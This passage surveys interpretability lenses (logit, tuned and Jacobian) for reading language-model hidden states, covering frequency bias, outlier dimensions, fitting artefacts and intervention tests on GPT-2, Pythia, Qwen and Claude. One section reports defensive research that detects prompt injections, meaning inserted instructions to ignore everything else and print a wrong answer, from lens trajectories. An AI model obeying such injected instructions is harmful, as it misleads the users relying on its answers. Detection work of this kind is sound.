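One easily isolated source in GPT-2 is the bias term of the final normalisation, a learned vector $b$ added after the hidden state is rescaled. Like the constant offset suspected in GPT-Neo, it adds a fixed amount, $w_i\cdot b$, to the logit of token $i$, whatever the text or the layer. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found that in GPT-2 small this amount follows word frequency closely (rank correlation 0.78). When they deleted $b$, the KL divergence between the model's average prediction and the word frequencies in its training text rose from 0.14 to 0.83 in GPT-2 small and to 0.34 in the medium model, but only to 0.17 in the large and XL models. Larger versions of GPT-2 evidently get their word frequencies mostly from elsewhere.

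In BERT-base, a model that fills in missing words, the states just before this step were almost at right angles to $b$. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that the hidden state has no frequency preference until the final step adds it. If GPT-2 small works the same way, the logit lens adds a preference for common words to every middle state it is applied to. The model's own output contains the same term, but the rest of the logit is usually specific enough to outweigh it there, which may not be the case in an early layer.

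Models without a bias term can have the same preference, because the unembedding rows encode frequency. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) found that a shared direction in the rows encodes output probability. *The Direction of Ignorance* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) examined Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models from 0.4 to 405 billion parameters, and found in each a single direction $d$ whose dot product with each token's row matches the logarithm of that token's frequency. In untrained Pythia models, fitting such a direction did hardly better than assuming that all tokens are equally common, so the direction comes from training.

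Any final state is then some multiple $\lambda$ of $d$ plus a remainder at right angles to it, and the model's probability for a word $w$ is approximately

$$p(w) \propto \text{frequency}(w)^{\lambda} \times L(w)$$

where $L(w)$ comes from the remainder. At $\lambda = 0$ the frequency term disappears, and a negative value penalises common words. On Wikipedia text, $\lambda$ started high and fell as the model read more of a passage. It stayed high when the researchers shuffled the tokens, and jumped back up when they switched to a different article halfway. In Llama 3.1 70B it fell below zero.

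These measurements come from the final state, where the model can adjust $\lambda$ to suit the text. A middle state may have a large component along $d$ for an unrelated reason, and the logit lens would still turn it into a list of common words.

Outlier dimensions, the few entries of a hidden state with extreme values, have a similar effect. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, ran eight models on 50,000 Wikipedia passages and found between 4 and 38 outliers in the last layer of each. In Pythia 12B, 36 of the 5,120 entries are outliers. When the researchers set all the entries except these 36 to zero, the model predicted only 195 different tokens, compared with 7,504 normally, and chose *the* for 15,272 of the passages. When they removed the 36 outliers instead, accuracy fell from 43% to 34% and the predictions became more varied. Removing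 36 random entries made almost no difference.

Five of the eight models behaved like this. OPT-13B and Gemma 9B lost almost no accuracy without their outliers. With only its four outliers left, OPT-13B produced *I* for nearly every passage.

Most of the outliers in Pythia 12B's last layer are not outliers in earlier layers. A lens on a middle layer therefore applies an unembedding suited to one set of extreme entries to a state with a different set. This could strongly favor a few fixed tokens, but there is no reason to expect them to be common words.

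### Row lengths depend on where the rows are centred

A token's logit is the length of its unembedding row times the length of the state times the cosine of the angle between them. The state's length is the same for every token, so the ranking depends only on the row's length and the angle. *Improving Lexical Choice in Neural Machine Translation* (2017) gives an example in which the correct name, *Fauci*, had the smaller angle but the more frequent *Chan* had the longer row. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025), which studies models that slip into the wrong language, found that tokens from languages with plentiful training data tend to rank higher because their rows are longer. Adjusting for row length removed the wrong-language tokens from the top ten.

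A long row doesn't always raise a token's score, because length magnifies negative scores too. The most common words also don't have the longest rows. Lopardo and colleagues found that, early in the training of OLMo-1B, row length rose with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then declined. Words such as *the* probably rank high more because of the direction of their rows than because of their length.

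There is a more basic problem with row lengths. Add the same vector $c$ to every row, and every logit changes by the same amount:

$$(w_i + c)\cdot h = w_i\cdot h + c\cdot h$$

Adding the same vector to every row of the unembedding adds the same constant to all logits. This leaves the softmax probabilities and the token list unchanged, but it changes the rows' lengths and the angles between them. In the toy model, *cat* (1, 0) and *fish* (−1, 0) have equal lengths and a cosine of −1. Adding (2, 0) to every row turns them into (3, 0) and (1, 0), so *cat* is now three times as long as *fish* and their cosine is +1.

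Row lengths and cosines must therefore be measured from a fixed reference point, usually the average row. Subtracting the average row from the original toy rows gives lengths of 1.51 for *fish*, 1.43 for *the*, 0.88 for *cat* and 0.53 for *dog*. Before centring, *the* was the longest and the other three were equal in length.

The shift can be large in real models. Earlier research found that output rows share an offset from the origin but are spread fairly evenly around their mean. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, cite work that traces the offset to Adam, a standard training algorithm. They centre the rows to keep the logits from growing so large that rounding errors destabilise training. TransformerLens, a software library for studying models' internals, centres the unembedding by default, according to *Measuring Affinity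 between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026). Two people can therefore get different row lengths for the same model if they load it differently.

Centring the rows leaves every token list unchanged, so it doesn't remove a preference for common words. To change the list, we have to subtract something that differs between tokens, such as each token's average logit over many texts. Weight projections have no texts to average over. *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) instead removes the one, four or eight strongest directions of the unembedding before projecting a weight vector, and reports how common the listed tokens are.

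### Filler tokens in rank scores

A lens can look accurate by ranking common words highly. In 2026 an independent experimenter tested lenses on GPT-2 small with 60 prompts, scoring each lens by the median rank it gave to the model's own top prediction. The contribution of the final bias term correlated with log word frequency at 0.656. Removing that term worsened the logit lens's median rank at layer 0 from 43 to 910. Some decline was expected, because the model's own prediction includes the term. But the term doesn't depend on the prompt, so a rank of 43 out of 50,257 tokens was much weaker evidence of accuracy than it seemed.

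The idea for this check came from a comment on *a global workspace in language models*, the blog post that introduced the J-lens. The commenter reported a correlation of about 0.67, and found that the subtraction shifted lists from GPT-2 small to words of below-median frequency but didn't do so for GPT-2 large. This fits the finding by Kobayashi and colleagues that the bias term matters little in the larger versions, and is a reason not to apply the GPT-2 small result to other models.

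The same experimenter then got a misleading improvement by setting all but the largest 1% of the entries in the J-lens's matrix to zero. The trimmed lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, whereas the full J-lens had lost at all 11. But trimming had removed most of the lens's information about the prompt. Its top five tokens were all filler, such as commas and spaces, and only nine different tokens ever came first across the 60 prompts. The surviving entries traced back to two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions.

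Figures from Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, show how well a fixed list of common tokens can do. The ten most common tokens made up about a third of Pythia 6.9B's top predictions on Wikipedia text, so a fixed list of those ten would pass a top-10 test about a third of the time. In the text itself, the hundred most common tokens make up roughly 40–45% of tokens and the thousand most common 60–65%, so a list sorted by frequency would give the actual next token a median rank between 100 and 1,000. The median rank of a model's predictions would probably be lower, because models choose common tokens more often than writers do. A lens's rank score should count as evidence that it reads the hidden state only if it beats the score of this list.

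In a search for a known intermediate, the same preference tends to cause misses instead, because filler takes up places in the top ten that *Texas* might have had. It can also cause false hits when the test compares only two words. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) studies adapters, which turn patches of an image into vectors that a language model can process. It measured how often *dog* outranked *cat* on patches showing a dog, then repeated the comparison on pictures of cats without dogs. Under the logit lens, *dog* beat *cat* on the cat's own patches until about layer 45. Someone who had used only dog pictures would have concluded that the lens recognised dogs. Subtracting one rate from the other left a score that was unstable until about layer 50 and dropped to zero around layers 25 and 41–43. There were only six images of each animal, but the control is easy to run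 and works for any pair of words.

### Do early layers guess common words?

Gupta and colleagues argue that common words at the top of early layers' lists reflect what the model is doing. They think early layers haven't yet gathered enough context, so the model guesses frequent tokens, and later layers refine these guesses. They used the tuned lens on GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. At the first layer of Pythia, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most common tokens, and the model's final prediction differed in about 80% of those cases.

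The plain logit lens gave the opposite result. Rare tokens (those outside the thousand most common) dominated its lists at early layers, and in Pythia it gave common tokens far too little probability. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens failing to decode early layers. They add that nearly the whole vocabulary is rare by this definition, so even a randomly ordered list would almost always have a rare token at the top.

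But the tuned lens can introduce its own bias toward common words. It multiplies the hidden state by a fitted matrix and adds a fitted constant, both chosen to bring its output close to the model's final prediction. If an early state contained no usable information about the next word, the best fit would ignore the state and use the constant to reproduce the model's average distribution. The lens would then put a common word at the top of every list because of its fitted constant rather than anything in the model's hidden state.

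Gupta and colleagues recognised that the lens might be responsible and ran two controls. They first checked whether the tuned lens gives common tokens too much probability on average. It didn't at the Pythia layers they plotted, where its averages matched those of the final output. But a lens that always returned the average distribution would also match. *The* makes up 4–5% of text, so such a lens would always give it about 5%, which is the right average but may still be enough to rank it first every time.

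In the second, better control, they retrained the lens on Pythia with the weight of *the* in the fit cut by a factor of 1,000, so that it counted about as much as a moderately common word. *The* was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers, and they conclude that the preference is in the hidden states. However, they reduced the weight of only one word. If a single direction in the unembedding encodes frequency, as Liu and colleagues found in Pythia, a lens that learns to favour commas, *of* and *and* will move along that direction and raise *the* as well. Reducing the weight of all common tokens would have been a stronger test.

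They also argue that an artefact of the fitting would appear at every layer, because the procedure is the same throughout, whereas common words dominate only in the early layers. But such an artefact could weaken in later layers, where the states contain more information about the next word and the fitted lens therefore depends less on its constant.

The same doubt applies to their finding that determiners such as *the* first reach the top of the list around layer 5 on average, while nouns and verbs do so only around layer 20. If *the* is at the top almost everywhere in the early layers, it will get there early whenever it turns out to be the right word. In a separate experiment that doesn't depend on the lens, they copied hidden states from one task into another and ran the rest of the model. The results support their account of how models choose between the options in a multiple-choice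 question, but the experiment doesn't test the claim about common words.

The tuned lens results are good evidence that early states contain little that a linear map can use to identify the next word. They are much weaker evidence that the model is predicting *the* at that stage. An ablation could help settle whether it is. If early layers do predict *the*, removing the direction that puts it on the list and running the remaining layers should make the model less likely to output it.

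## The tuned lens: what a fitted correction adds

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens for models such as GPT-Neo and BLOOM, where the logit lens produces noise or repeats the input. The fitted correction makes the lens much better at predicting the model's output, but worse at showing how the model arrives at that output.

### Fitting the correction

The logit lens sets everything the later layers would add to zero. The first step towards the tuned lens is to replace that zero with a constant vector $b_\ell$, learned separately for each layer:

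$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

In the toy model, the later layers add (−1, 2) to the middle state (2, 1). If they added the same vector for every text, setting $b_\ell$ to (−1, 2) would make the lens exactly right. Real layers add a different vector for each text, so a constant can capture only what those vectors have in common.

A constant can't undo a change of coordinates either. If the model stores its middle states after a quarter turn, so that (2, 1) becomes (−1, 2), no single shift will put all of them back in place. The second step therefore adds a matrix $A_\ell$:

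$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}[A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell]$$

For the turned state, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) gives back (2, 1), and adding the constant (−1, 2) gives the model's final state, (1, 3). The top word is now *dog*, the model's answer, although the middle state alone would give *cat*. Turning the state back only translates it, whereas adding (−1, 2) does the later layers' work for them. The fit doesn't distinguish between the two, because it rewards only a match with the model's final output:

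$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the model's final distribution, $q_\ell$ is the lens's, and the average runs over a large sample of text. Belrose and colleagues used the model's own prediction as the target, rather than the actual next word, so that training wouldn't push the lens to learn information the model doesn't have. But the lens can still learn information that the model computes only in its last layers.

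Training a tuned lens takes little compute. It starts with $A_\ell$ as the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and runs for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 65 million tokens. A full set of lenses took less than an hour to train on eight A40 GPUs. The lens keeps the model's own unembedding, so for the largest GPT-2 each layer's matrix needs only 2.6 million numbers, compared with 80 million for a new unembedding. Learning a new unembedding took longer and often gave worse predictions. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) used the same number of steps and tokens for Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 8 or 9 billion parameters.

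### How well it predicts

Belrose and colleagues scored the lenses by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a predictor is about the actual next token. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. On held-out text, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models and of GPT-NeoX-20B, a larger model with the same architecture. Its results also varied less from one model to another. On BLOOM-560M, the tuned lens did better whether or not both lenses kept the model's last layer, so the fitted map does more than replace that layer.

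Training minimises something very close to this score, so the improvement is no surprise.

A map fitted to one layer of Pythia 12B usually works on nearby layers with little loss. The loss grows with the drift between layers. It is also greater when a map moves from a layer with the two outlier entries to one without them than when it moves the other way.

The maps also transfer between related models. Belrose and colleagues fitted a lens to LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, using Vicuna's own unembedding. On chat transcripts, it matched a lens trained on Vicuna. On general web text, its KL divergence from the model's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of the Vicuna-trained lens. They conclude that fine-tuning barely changes the representations the lens relies on. This conclusion may be a little strong, since 0.3 bits per byte is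 more than 1 bit per token if a token averages four bytes, but the transferred lens still clearly beat the logit lens.

### Causal tests

A lens can predict well by relying on features that the model itself ignores. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues developed causal basis extraction, which looks for the directions that matter most to the lens. The influence of a direction $v$ is the average change in the lens's output when $v$ is removed:

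$$\sigma(v) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\ell(h)\,\|\,q_\ell(h_{-v})\big)\big]$$

$h_{-v}$ is the hidden state with its component along $v$ replaced by that component's average over the data (mean ablation). The search finds the most influential direction, then the most influential one at right angles to it, and so on. This search uses only the lens. The researchers then ablated each direction in the model's own hidden states, ran the remaining layers and measured how much the final prediction changed.

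At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions that had the most influence on the lens's output also had the most influence on the model's (rank correlation 0.89), and no direction influenced only the lens. The model was more sensitive than the lens, since ablating any direction changed its output by at least 0.002 bits, even if that direction hardly affected the lens.

A second experiment tested whether changes to the hidden state shift the lens's and the model's probabilities in the same way. It replaced the hidden state's values along the lens's ten most influential directions with values from another text, then compared the resulting shifts. In Pythia 160M, the shifts agreed better at later layers. At every layer, they agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

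These are good tests of whether the lens uses information that the model also uses, but neither can detect a lens that shows what later layers will compute instead of what the current layer represents. Suppose a middle layer represents *Mars*, later layers use it to produce *red*, and the lens already shows *red* at the middle layer. Removing the *Mars* direction would make *red* less likely in both the lens's list and the model's output, so the lens would pass both tests without ever showing *Mars*.

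### The constant in early layers

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper that introduced the J-lens, also re-examined the tuned lens. It mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, and numbered the model's layers from 0 to 100 by depth. In the first third of the model, the tuned lens and the logit lens gave very different lists of tokens, even though the two lenses associated nearly the same direction with a given token (average cosine similarity about 0.9).

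Those directions depend on the matrix $A_\ell$ but not on the constant $b_\ell$. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the constant, the KL divergence between the two lenses' outputs fell almost to zero. So in these layers the matrix is effectively the identity, and the tuned lens's advantage comes from $b_\ell$, a vector that is the same for every text.

This makes it even less clear whether the common words at the top of Gupta and colleagues' early tuned-lens lists came from the hidden states or from the fitted constant. But Gupta and colleagues studied other models, where the balance between matrix and constant may differ. A constant alone probably can't explain how often Lombardo and colleagues' fitted correction found the final token in early layers, because it would put the same word first almost every time.

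The matrix starts as the identity, and weight decay pulls it back there. If it stays close to the identity, the cause might be short training or strong weight decay, as well as a lack of usable information.

A control that Belrose and colleagues ran on the weights of a small Pythia model suggests that the fitted map can affect token lists regardless of what it is applied to. They projected real and randomly shuffled weight vectors through both lenses and scored each list by how similar its words were in meaning. Scores for real weights rose from 0.07–0.12 with the logit lens to 0.12–0.17 with the tuned lens, but scores for shuffled weights also rose, from about 0.07 to 0.12–0.15. They report that the gap between real and shuffled weights was consistently larger with the tuned lens, but their figures show this for only five of the eight kinds of weight vector tested. Both lenses seemed to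 do poorly in larger models.

### Skipping to the answer

On a multi-step prompt with the answer *red*, the J-lens showed *color*, then *Mars*, then *red* at successively higher layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The logit lens gave meaningless fragments below layer 58 but showed *Mars* and *red* above it. The tuned lens ranked *red* first from layer 38 onwards. *Mars* appeared further down its list at some layers, so a reader who looked only at the top word would have missed it.

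The same thing happened on other prompts. The tuned lens showed the next letter of a protein sequence that the J-lens identified as a fluorescent protein, and it showed whitespace on a poem and on a face drawn in punctuation marks. Gurnee and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, but the tuned lens also found the fewest known intermediates when they scored all three lenses.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda wrote at Anthropic's request, cites evidence against the possibility that Claude had already worked out *red* by layer 38 and the other lenses were slow to show it. On multi-step prompts, swapping the intermediate in the middle layers changed the model's answer much more often than swapping the answer itself. If the model had already worked out the answer and was using it, we would expect swapping the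 answer to work at least as well.

How can a lens show an answer that the model hasn't computed? Nanda's explanation is that a fitted map learns what usually follows from a hidden state, including the results of later computation. (Nanda describes the tuned lens as a regression from one hidden state to another. It actually fits output probabilities, but the argument still applies.)

Suppose a later layer adds one unit of *red* only if the text is about Mars and asks for a colour, and that half of all texts about Mars ask for one. If the map can use only the *Mars* direction, its best prediction when *Mars* is present is the average, half a unit of *red*. It would add that half unit even for a text about the length of the Martian year. If the map can also use the rest of the hidden state, it can detect whether the text asks for a colour, which improves its prediction.

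The J-lens uses an average derivative, which measures how much more *red* the later layers would add if the state contained slightly more *Mars*. The layer in this example is inactive in 99.95% of texts, and the derivative is zero in those texts, so the average is close to zero. *Mars* itself still passes through the residual stream.

The training loss also penalizes the tuned lens for showing the intermediate. Suppose the model's final output gives *red* a probability of 0.9. A lens that gave *Mars* 0.5 and *red* 0.4, and matched the model on everything else, would have a loss of $0.9 \times \ln(0.9/0.4) = 0.73$ nats. Moving all the probability from *Mars* to *red* would reduce the loss to zero. So the better the lens fits, the less probability it can give *Mars* unless the model is about to output it.

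Gurnee and colleagues also tried another fitted method, the template lens. It averages the hidden states from passages where a given word is about to come next, then finds the direction that best separates them from the hidden states of passages leading to other words. It too sometimes showed the answer prematurely in early layers, which suggests that the problem comes from fitting to upcoming output in general, not from the details of the tuned lens.

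Some researchers now avoid the tuned lens for this reason. *Reading Between the Dots* used the logit lens to look for hidden arithmetic because the tuned lens's training target favours the eventual output over intermediate values. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, gives the same warning, though its evidence comes from the Claude experiments.

### When prediction is the purpose

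None of this matters if the aim is to follow the model's prediction through the layers. In Gurnee and colleagues' own tests, the tuned lens predicted Claude's output best at every depth, and the J-lens did worse than even the logit lens through most of the model.

Researchers can use the predictions to estimate how hard a question is. Belrose and colleagues measured the layer after which Pythia 12B's top answer stopped changing, and compared it with how late in training the model had settled on its answer to the same question. The two should rise together if hard questions need more layers. With the tuned lens, they were positively correlated on all 11 tasks, and the correlation was higher than with the logit lens on eight of them. For recognising duplicate questions, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens.

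They also tried to detect prompt injections, which here were added instructions to ignore everything else and print a wrong answer. For each prompt, they recorded how the probabilities of the possible answers changed across the layers of Pythia 12B, then used a standard outlier detector to flag unusual patterns. The baseline used no lens and measured how far a middle layer's hidden state was from its normal range. The table gives the chance that a detector rates a random injected prompt as more unusual than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

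| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Hidden state, no lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MC TACO | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| QQP | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

The tuned lens is clearly better than the logit lens here, but it beats the baseline on only one task. The predictions can be used to detect an attack, but the vocabulary projection seems mostly unnecessary for that.

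*What do your logits know?* applied the tuned lens to three models that answer questions about images, such as "Is there a gray sphere in the image?" The preferred answer switched between yes and no across layers more often when the image was noisier or the object less prominent. The paper suggests that such images prolong the model's deliberation, though some of the switching in early layers may come from the lens.

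The scores for *yes* and *no* also contained information about things the question hadn't mentioned. A linear probe given those two scores from every layer of Qwen3-VL-8B could estimate the number of other objects in a picture with an average error of 1.1. The error was 1.8 with only the two final scores and 0.6 with the full hidden state. So the tuned lens preserves some information besides the answer, even though none of it is visible as words.

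What a fitted lens shows also depends on its target. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six models long strings of letters generated by random processes with known probabilities. They fitted tuned lenses to the true probabilities instead of to the model's output. In most cases, these lenses predicted the next letter better than the model did. The hidden states evidently contained useful information that the model's output didn't fully reflect. Training a lens to match the output does not reward it for revealing this information, because any improvement on the model's prediction counts as an error.

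### When the choice of lens changes little

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, asked whether experiments on open models can explain closed ones. They used the logit lens to find the depth at which pairs of open models begin to agree on true-or-false questions. They then repeated the analysis with tuned lenses on 100 held-out prompts and found no sign that the choice of lens mattered much. They call this check exploratory because it used one training run and only some of the layers.

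Their measure may also be insensitive to the difference between the lenses. It correlates two models' scores for *true* minus *false* across prompts, and adding the same amount to all of one model's scores doesn't change the correlation. If we ignore normalisation, the tuned lens's constant only shifts the scores in this way. So if the lenses differ mainly by a constant in early layers, as they did in Claude, the correlation would be nearly the same with either lens.

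*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the logit lens to classify whether a model already favoured the correct answer at each step of its written reasoning. A tuned lens gave the same classification at least 99.2% of the time in four combinations of model and benchmark. According to the paper, this confirms that the logit lens's assumption of linearity causes no systematic bias. But the tuned lens makes nearly the same assumption, and it was fitted on 30 examples, which may have been too few to make it differ much from the logit lens.

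The same paper's comparison with Patchscopes is more informative. Patchscopes copies a hidden state into a different prompt and has the model express it in words. At middle layers, the logit lens agreed with Patchscopes on only 75.6% of steps. On the rest, only Patchscopes gave the correct answer.

*LatentLens* (2026) measured how often the lists for image patches were interpretable in four combinations of language model and image encoder. The tuned lens improved on the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points in one combination and did worse in the other three. This may be the same problem as with the poem and the punctuation face, since a model's next-token prediction at an image patch may be unrelated to what the patch shows.

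## The Jacobian lens on Claude, Qwen and GPT-2

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the J-lens, which corrects the hidden state with an average derivative instead of a map fitted to the model's predictions. On Claude, the J-lens found more intermediate steps than the logit lens or the tuned lens, and other researchers got similar results on Qwen. On GPT-2, it did worse than the logit lens, but the tests were poorly suited to the J-lens.

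### From a derivative to a token list

Suppose we slightly change one hidden state, at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, and run the rest of the model. The final hidden state changes at that position, and attention carries the effect to later positions too. For a small enough change, the effect at position $t'$ is linear:

$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\Delta h_{\ell,t}$$

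The fraction is a Jacobian, a square matrix of derivatives. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in entry $i$ of the final state per unit change in entry $j$ of the earlier state.

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever use that prompt makes of the word. To isolate the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues averaged over starting positions, over the present and all later positions, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

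$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The Jacobian lens multiplies a hidden state by $J_\ell$, then applies the usual normalisation and unembedding to produce a list of tokens. The top tokens are words that the hidden state makes the model more likely to say, now or later, on average across contexts. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

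The toy model shows how the J-lens differs from the tuned lens. In the version that stores its middle state (2, 1) after a quarter turn, as (−1, 2), the later layers turn the state back and add (−1, 2). Turning it back is a linear step, so its derivative is its own matrix, with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The added vector is constant, so its derivative is zero. The J-lens therefore recovers (2, 1), with *cat* on top, whereas the tuned lens also learned to add the constant and puts *dog* on top. In a real model, what the later layers add depends on the hidden state, so the derivative includes some of it.

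In practice, Gurnee and colleagues differentiated the output of the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise. Each prompt requires thousands of backward passes (the procedure that computes derivatives), one for every entry of the residual stream. But on Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten prompts were enough to beat both other lenses. Nanda reports fitting a J-lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour, using four prompts and eight H200 GPUs.

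### Why a derivative might not guess ahead

According to Nanda, the J-lens has an advantage because a regression learns what later layers usually compute, whereas a derivative measures only the effect of a tiny increase in one concept. That increase is too small to switch on a computation that was off, so the derivative mostly reflects the concept itself.

Including later positions also helps. In the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves *basketball* as soon as it processes *Jordan*, along with other facts such as *Chicago*, before the rest of the sentence determines which fact is needed. *Basketball* is unlikely to be the next word, but the model may well output it later, and the J-lens counts that later effect.

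Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that the first part of this explanation depends on how the hidden states are distributed. Write $f(h)$ for the average final state that follows from a hidden state $h$. If the hidden states have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, a result called Stein's lemma gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

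The right-hand side is the slope of the best-fitting linear regression. So for Gaussian states, the average derivative and this slope are the same matrix, and using the derivative doesn't avoid the problems of regression.

The regression slope and the average derivative can differ when the amounts are not Gaussian. Suppose the amount of *Mars* in a hidden state is 1 in a few texts and 0 in the rest, and a later layer adds one unit of *red* whenever the amount exceeds 0.5. The regression slope from *Mars* to *red* is 1, but the derivative is 0 in every text because no text is near the threshold. If the amounts were Gaussian, a few texts would fall close to 0.5, where *red* rises steeply, and their large derivatives would raise the average to the regression slope.

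Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that real hidden states are far from Gaussian. Nanda's explanation can therefore still be right. Yan and colleagues treat the gap between the two matrices as an error in the J-lens. Their estimate of the lens's total error was larger in the early layers of Qwen3-8B, which they offer as the reason the lens fails there. If Nanda is right, at least part of the gap between the matrices is what makes the J-lens useful.

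Comparing the J-lens with the tuned lens doesn't settle whether using a derivative matters in itself, because the tuned lens is fitted only to the next token while the J-lens includes later ones. A J-lens restricted to the current position gives a better comparison. According to Nanda, these restricted versions beat the logit lens only mildly, so most of the measured advantage comes from later positions. But the tuned lens lost to the logit lens, so even a mild win is some evidence that the derivative itself matters.

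However, fitting evidently doesn't stop a lens from finding intermediates. The template lens is fitted, and it found single-token intermediates about as well as the J-lens did, although it sometimes showed the answer too early.

### Six sets of prompts

Gurnee and colleagues tested the three lenses on six sets of prompts. In each prompt, the model must compute a known single-token concept that appears in neither the input nor the predicted output. The table gives an example from each set.

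| Prompt set | Example of a known intermediate | J-lens's lead over the logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step facts | *Mars*, for the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun | Modest |
| Association | *fame*, for a passage about strangers who point and hold up phones | Modest |
| Multilingual | *big*, for a question in Chinese about the opposite of "small" | Substantial |
| Order of operations | 21, in (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 | Substantial |
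| Poetry | The rhyme planned for the end of the next line | Substantial |
| Typos | The correct spelling of a misspelled word | Substantial |

For each prompt, they chose one token position in advance and counted a hit if the concept was among the top k tokens at any layer. They combined the hit rates for many values of k into one score, which is 1 for a lens that always ranks the concept first. The J-lens scored highest on all six sets, and the tuned lens came last overall. The tuned lens found almost nothing on association and poetry. The chosen position in those sets was a full stop or a line break, where the next token has little to do with the concept.

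An online tutorial, *The Jacobian lens*, ran the same six sets over layers 1 to 23 of a model and also found the J-lens ahead on every one. On typos, the J-lens scored 0.781 and the logit lens scored 0.432.

Counting a hit at any layer can raise every lens's score, and it may understate the J-lens's advantage. A concept that the J-lens shows halfway through the model often remains in the hidden state until later layers, where the logit lens can also read it. Both lenses then get the same score, even though only the J-lens showed when the concept first appeared.

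Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49. On the paper's scale of layers from 0 to 100, the J-lens ranked 21 highest at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the last few layers. Copying hidden states between prompts showed that each number affected the calculation at the same depths where the J-lens ranked it highest.

Six sets is still a narrow test, and the team that built the lens also wrote the prompts. *WorkspaceBench*, a later benchmark for tools that turn hidden states into text, has 3,356 questions in 27 families.

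### Ablations and swaps

A lens could list the right word but have the wrong direction for it, so Gurnee and colleagues tested the J-lens directions by intervening on the running model. Each token's direction is its J-lens vector, the token's row of $W_U J_\ell$. On the multi-step prompts, removing the J-lens vector for the intermediate changed the model's output about twice as much, by KL divergence, as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens vector.

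They also swapped one concept for another. Let $V$ hold the vectors for the two concepts, and let $c = V^{+}h$ be the amounts of each in the hidden state, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. The swap exchanges the two amounts and leaves everything at right angles to both vectors unchanged:

$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Here $\sigma$ reverses the order of the two entries. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping *spider* for *ant* changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 multi-step prompts, with the replacement concept chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced its answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Logit-lens and tuned-lens vectors did worse in all three models.

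*Understanding AI from the Inside* goes further and calls the logit lens and tuned lens largely useless for interventions. That is too strong, because logit-lens swaps worked in 38% of the pairs that Zahedi and colleagues tried on Gemma.

A control experiment shows that the J-lens vectors capture most of what affects these answers. Gurnee and colleagues built a direction for each intermediate concept without the J-lens, by averaging hidden states from prompts that imply the concept and subtracting the average over all concepts. They split each direction into a combination of up to 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part made up only about 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, and in only 6% when they also held the J-lens part of the hidden state fixed.

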